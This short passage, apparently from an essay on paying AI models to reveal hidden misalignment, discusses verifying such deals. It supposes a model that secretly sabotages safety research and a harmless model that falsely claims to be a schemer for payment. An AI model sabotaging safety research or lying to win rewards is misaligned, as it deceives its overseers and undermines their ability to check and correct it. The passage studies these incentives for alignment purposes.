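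The sponsor needs to know that the model was hiding something, since the offer might prompt a harmless model to claim to be a schemer. People can check a security hole and pay for it immediately. They may not be able to check whether a model has stopped sabotaging safety research until they have better tools for reading its motives, so Redwood Research would hold most of the money in trust until then. The longer the model has to wait, the more it has to trust that the payment will come.
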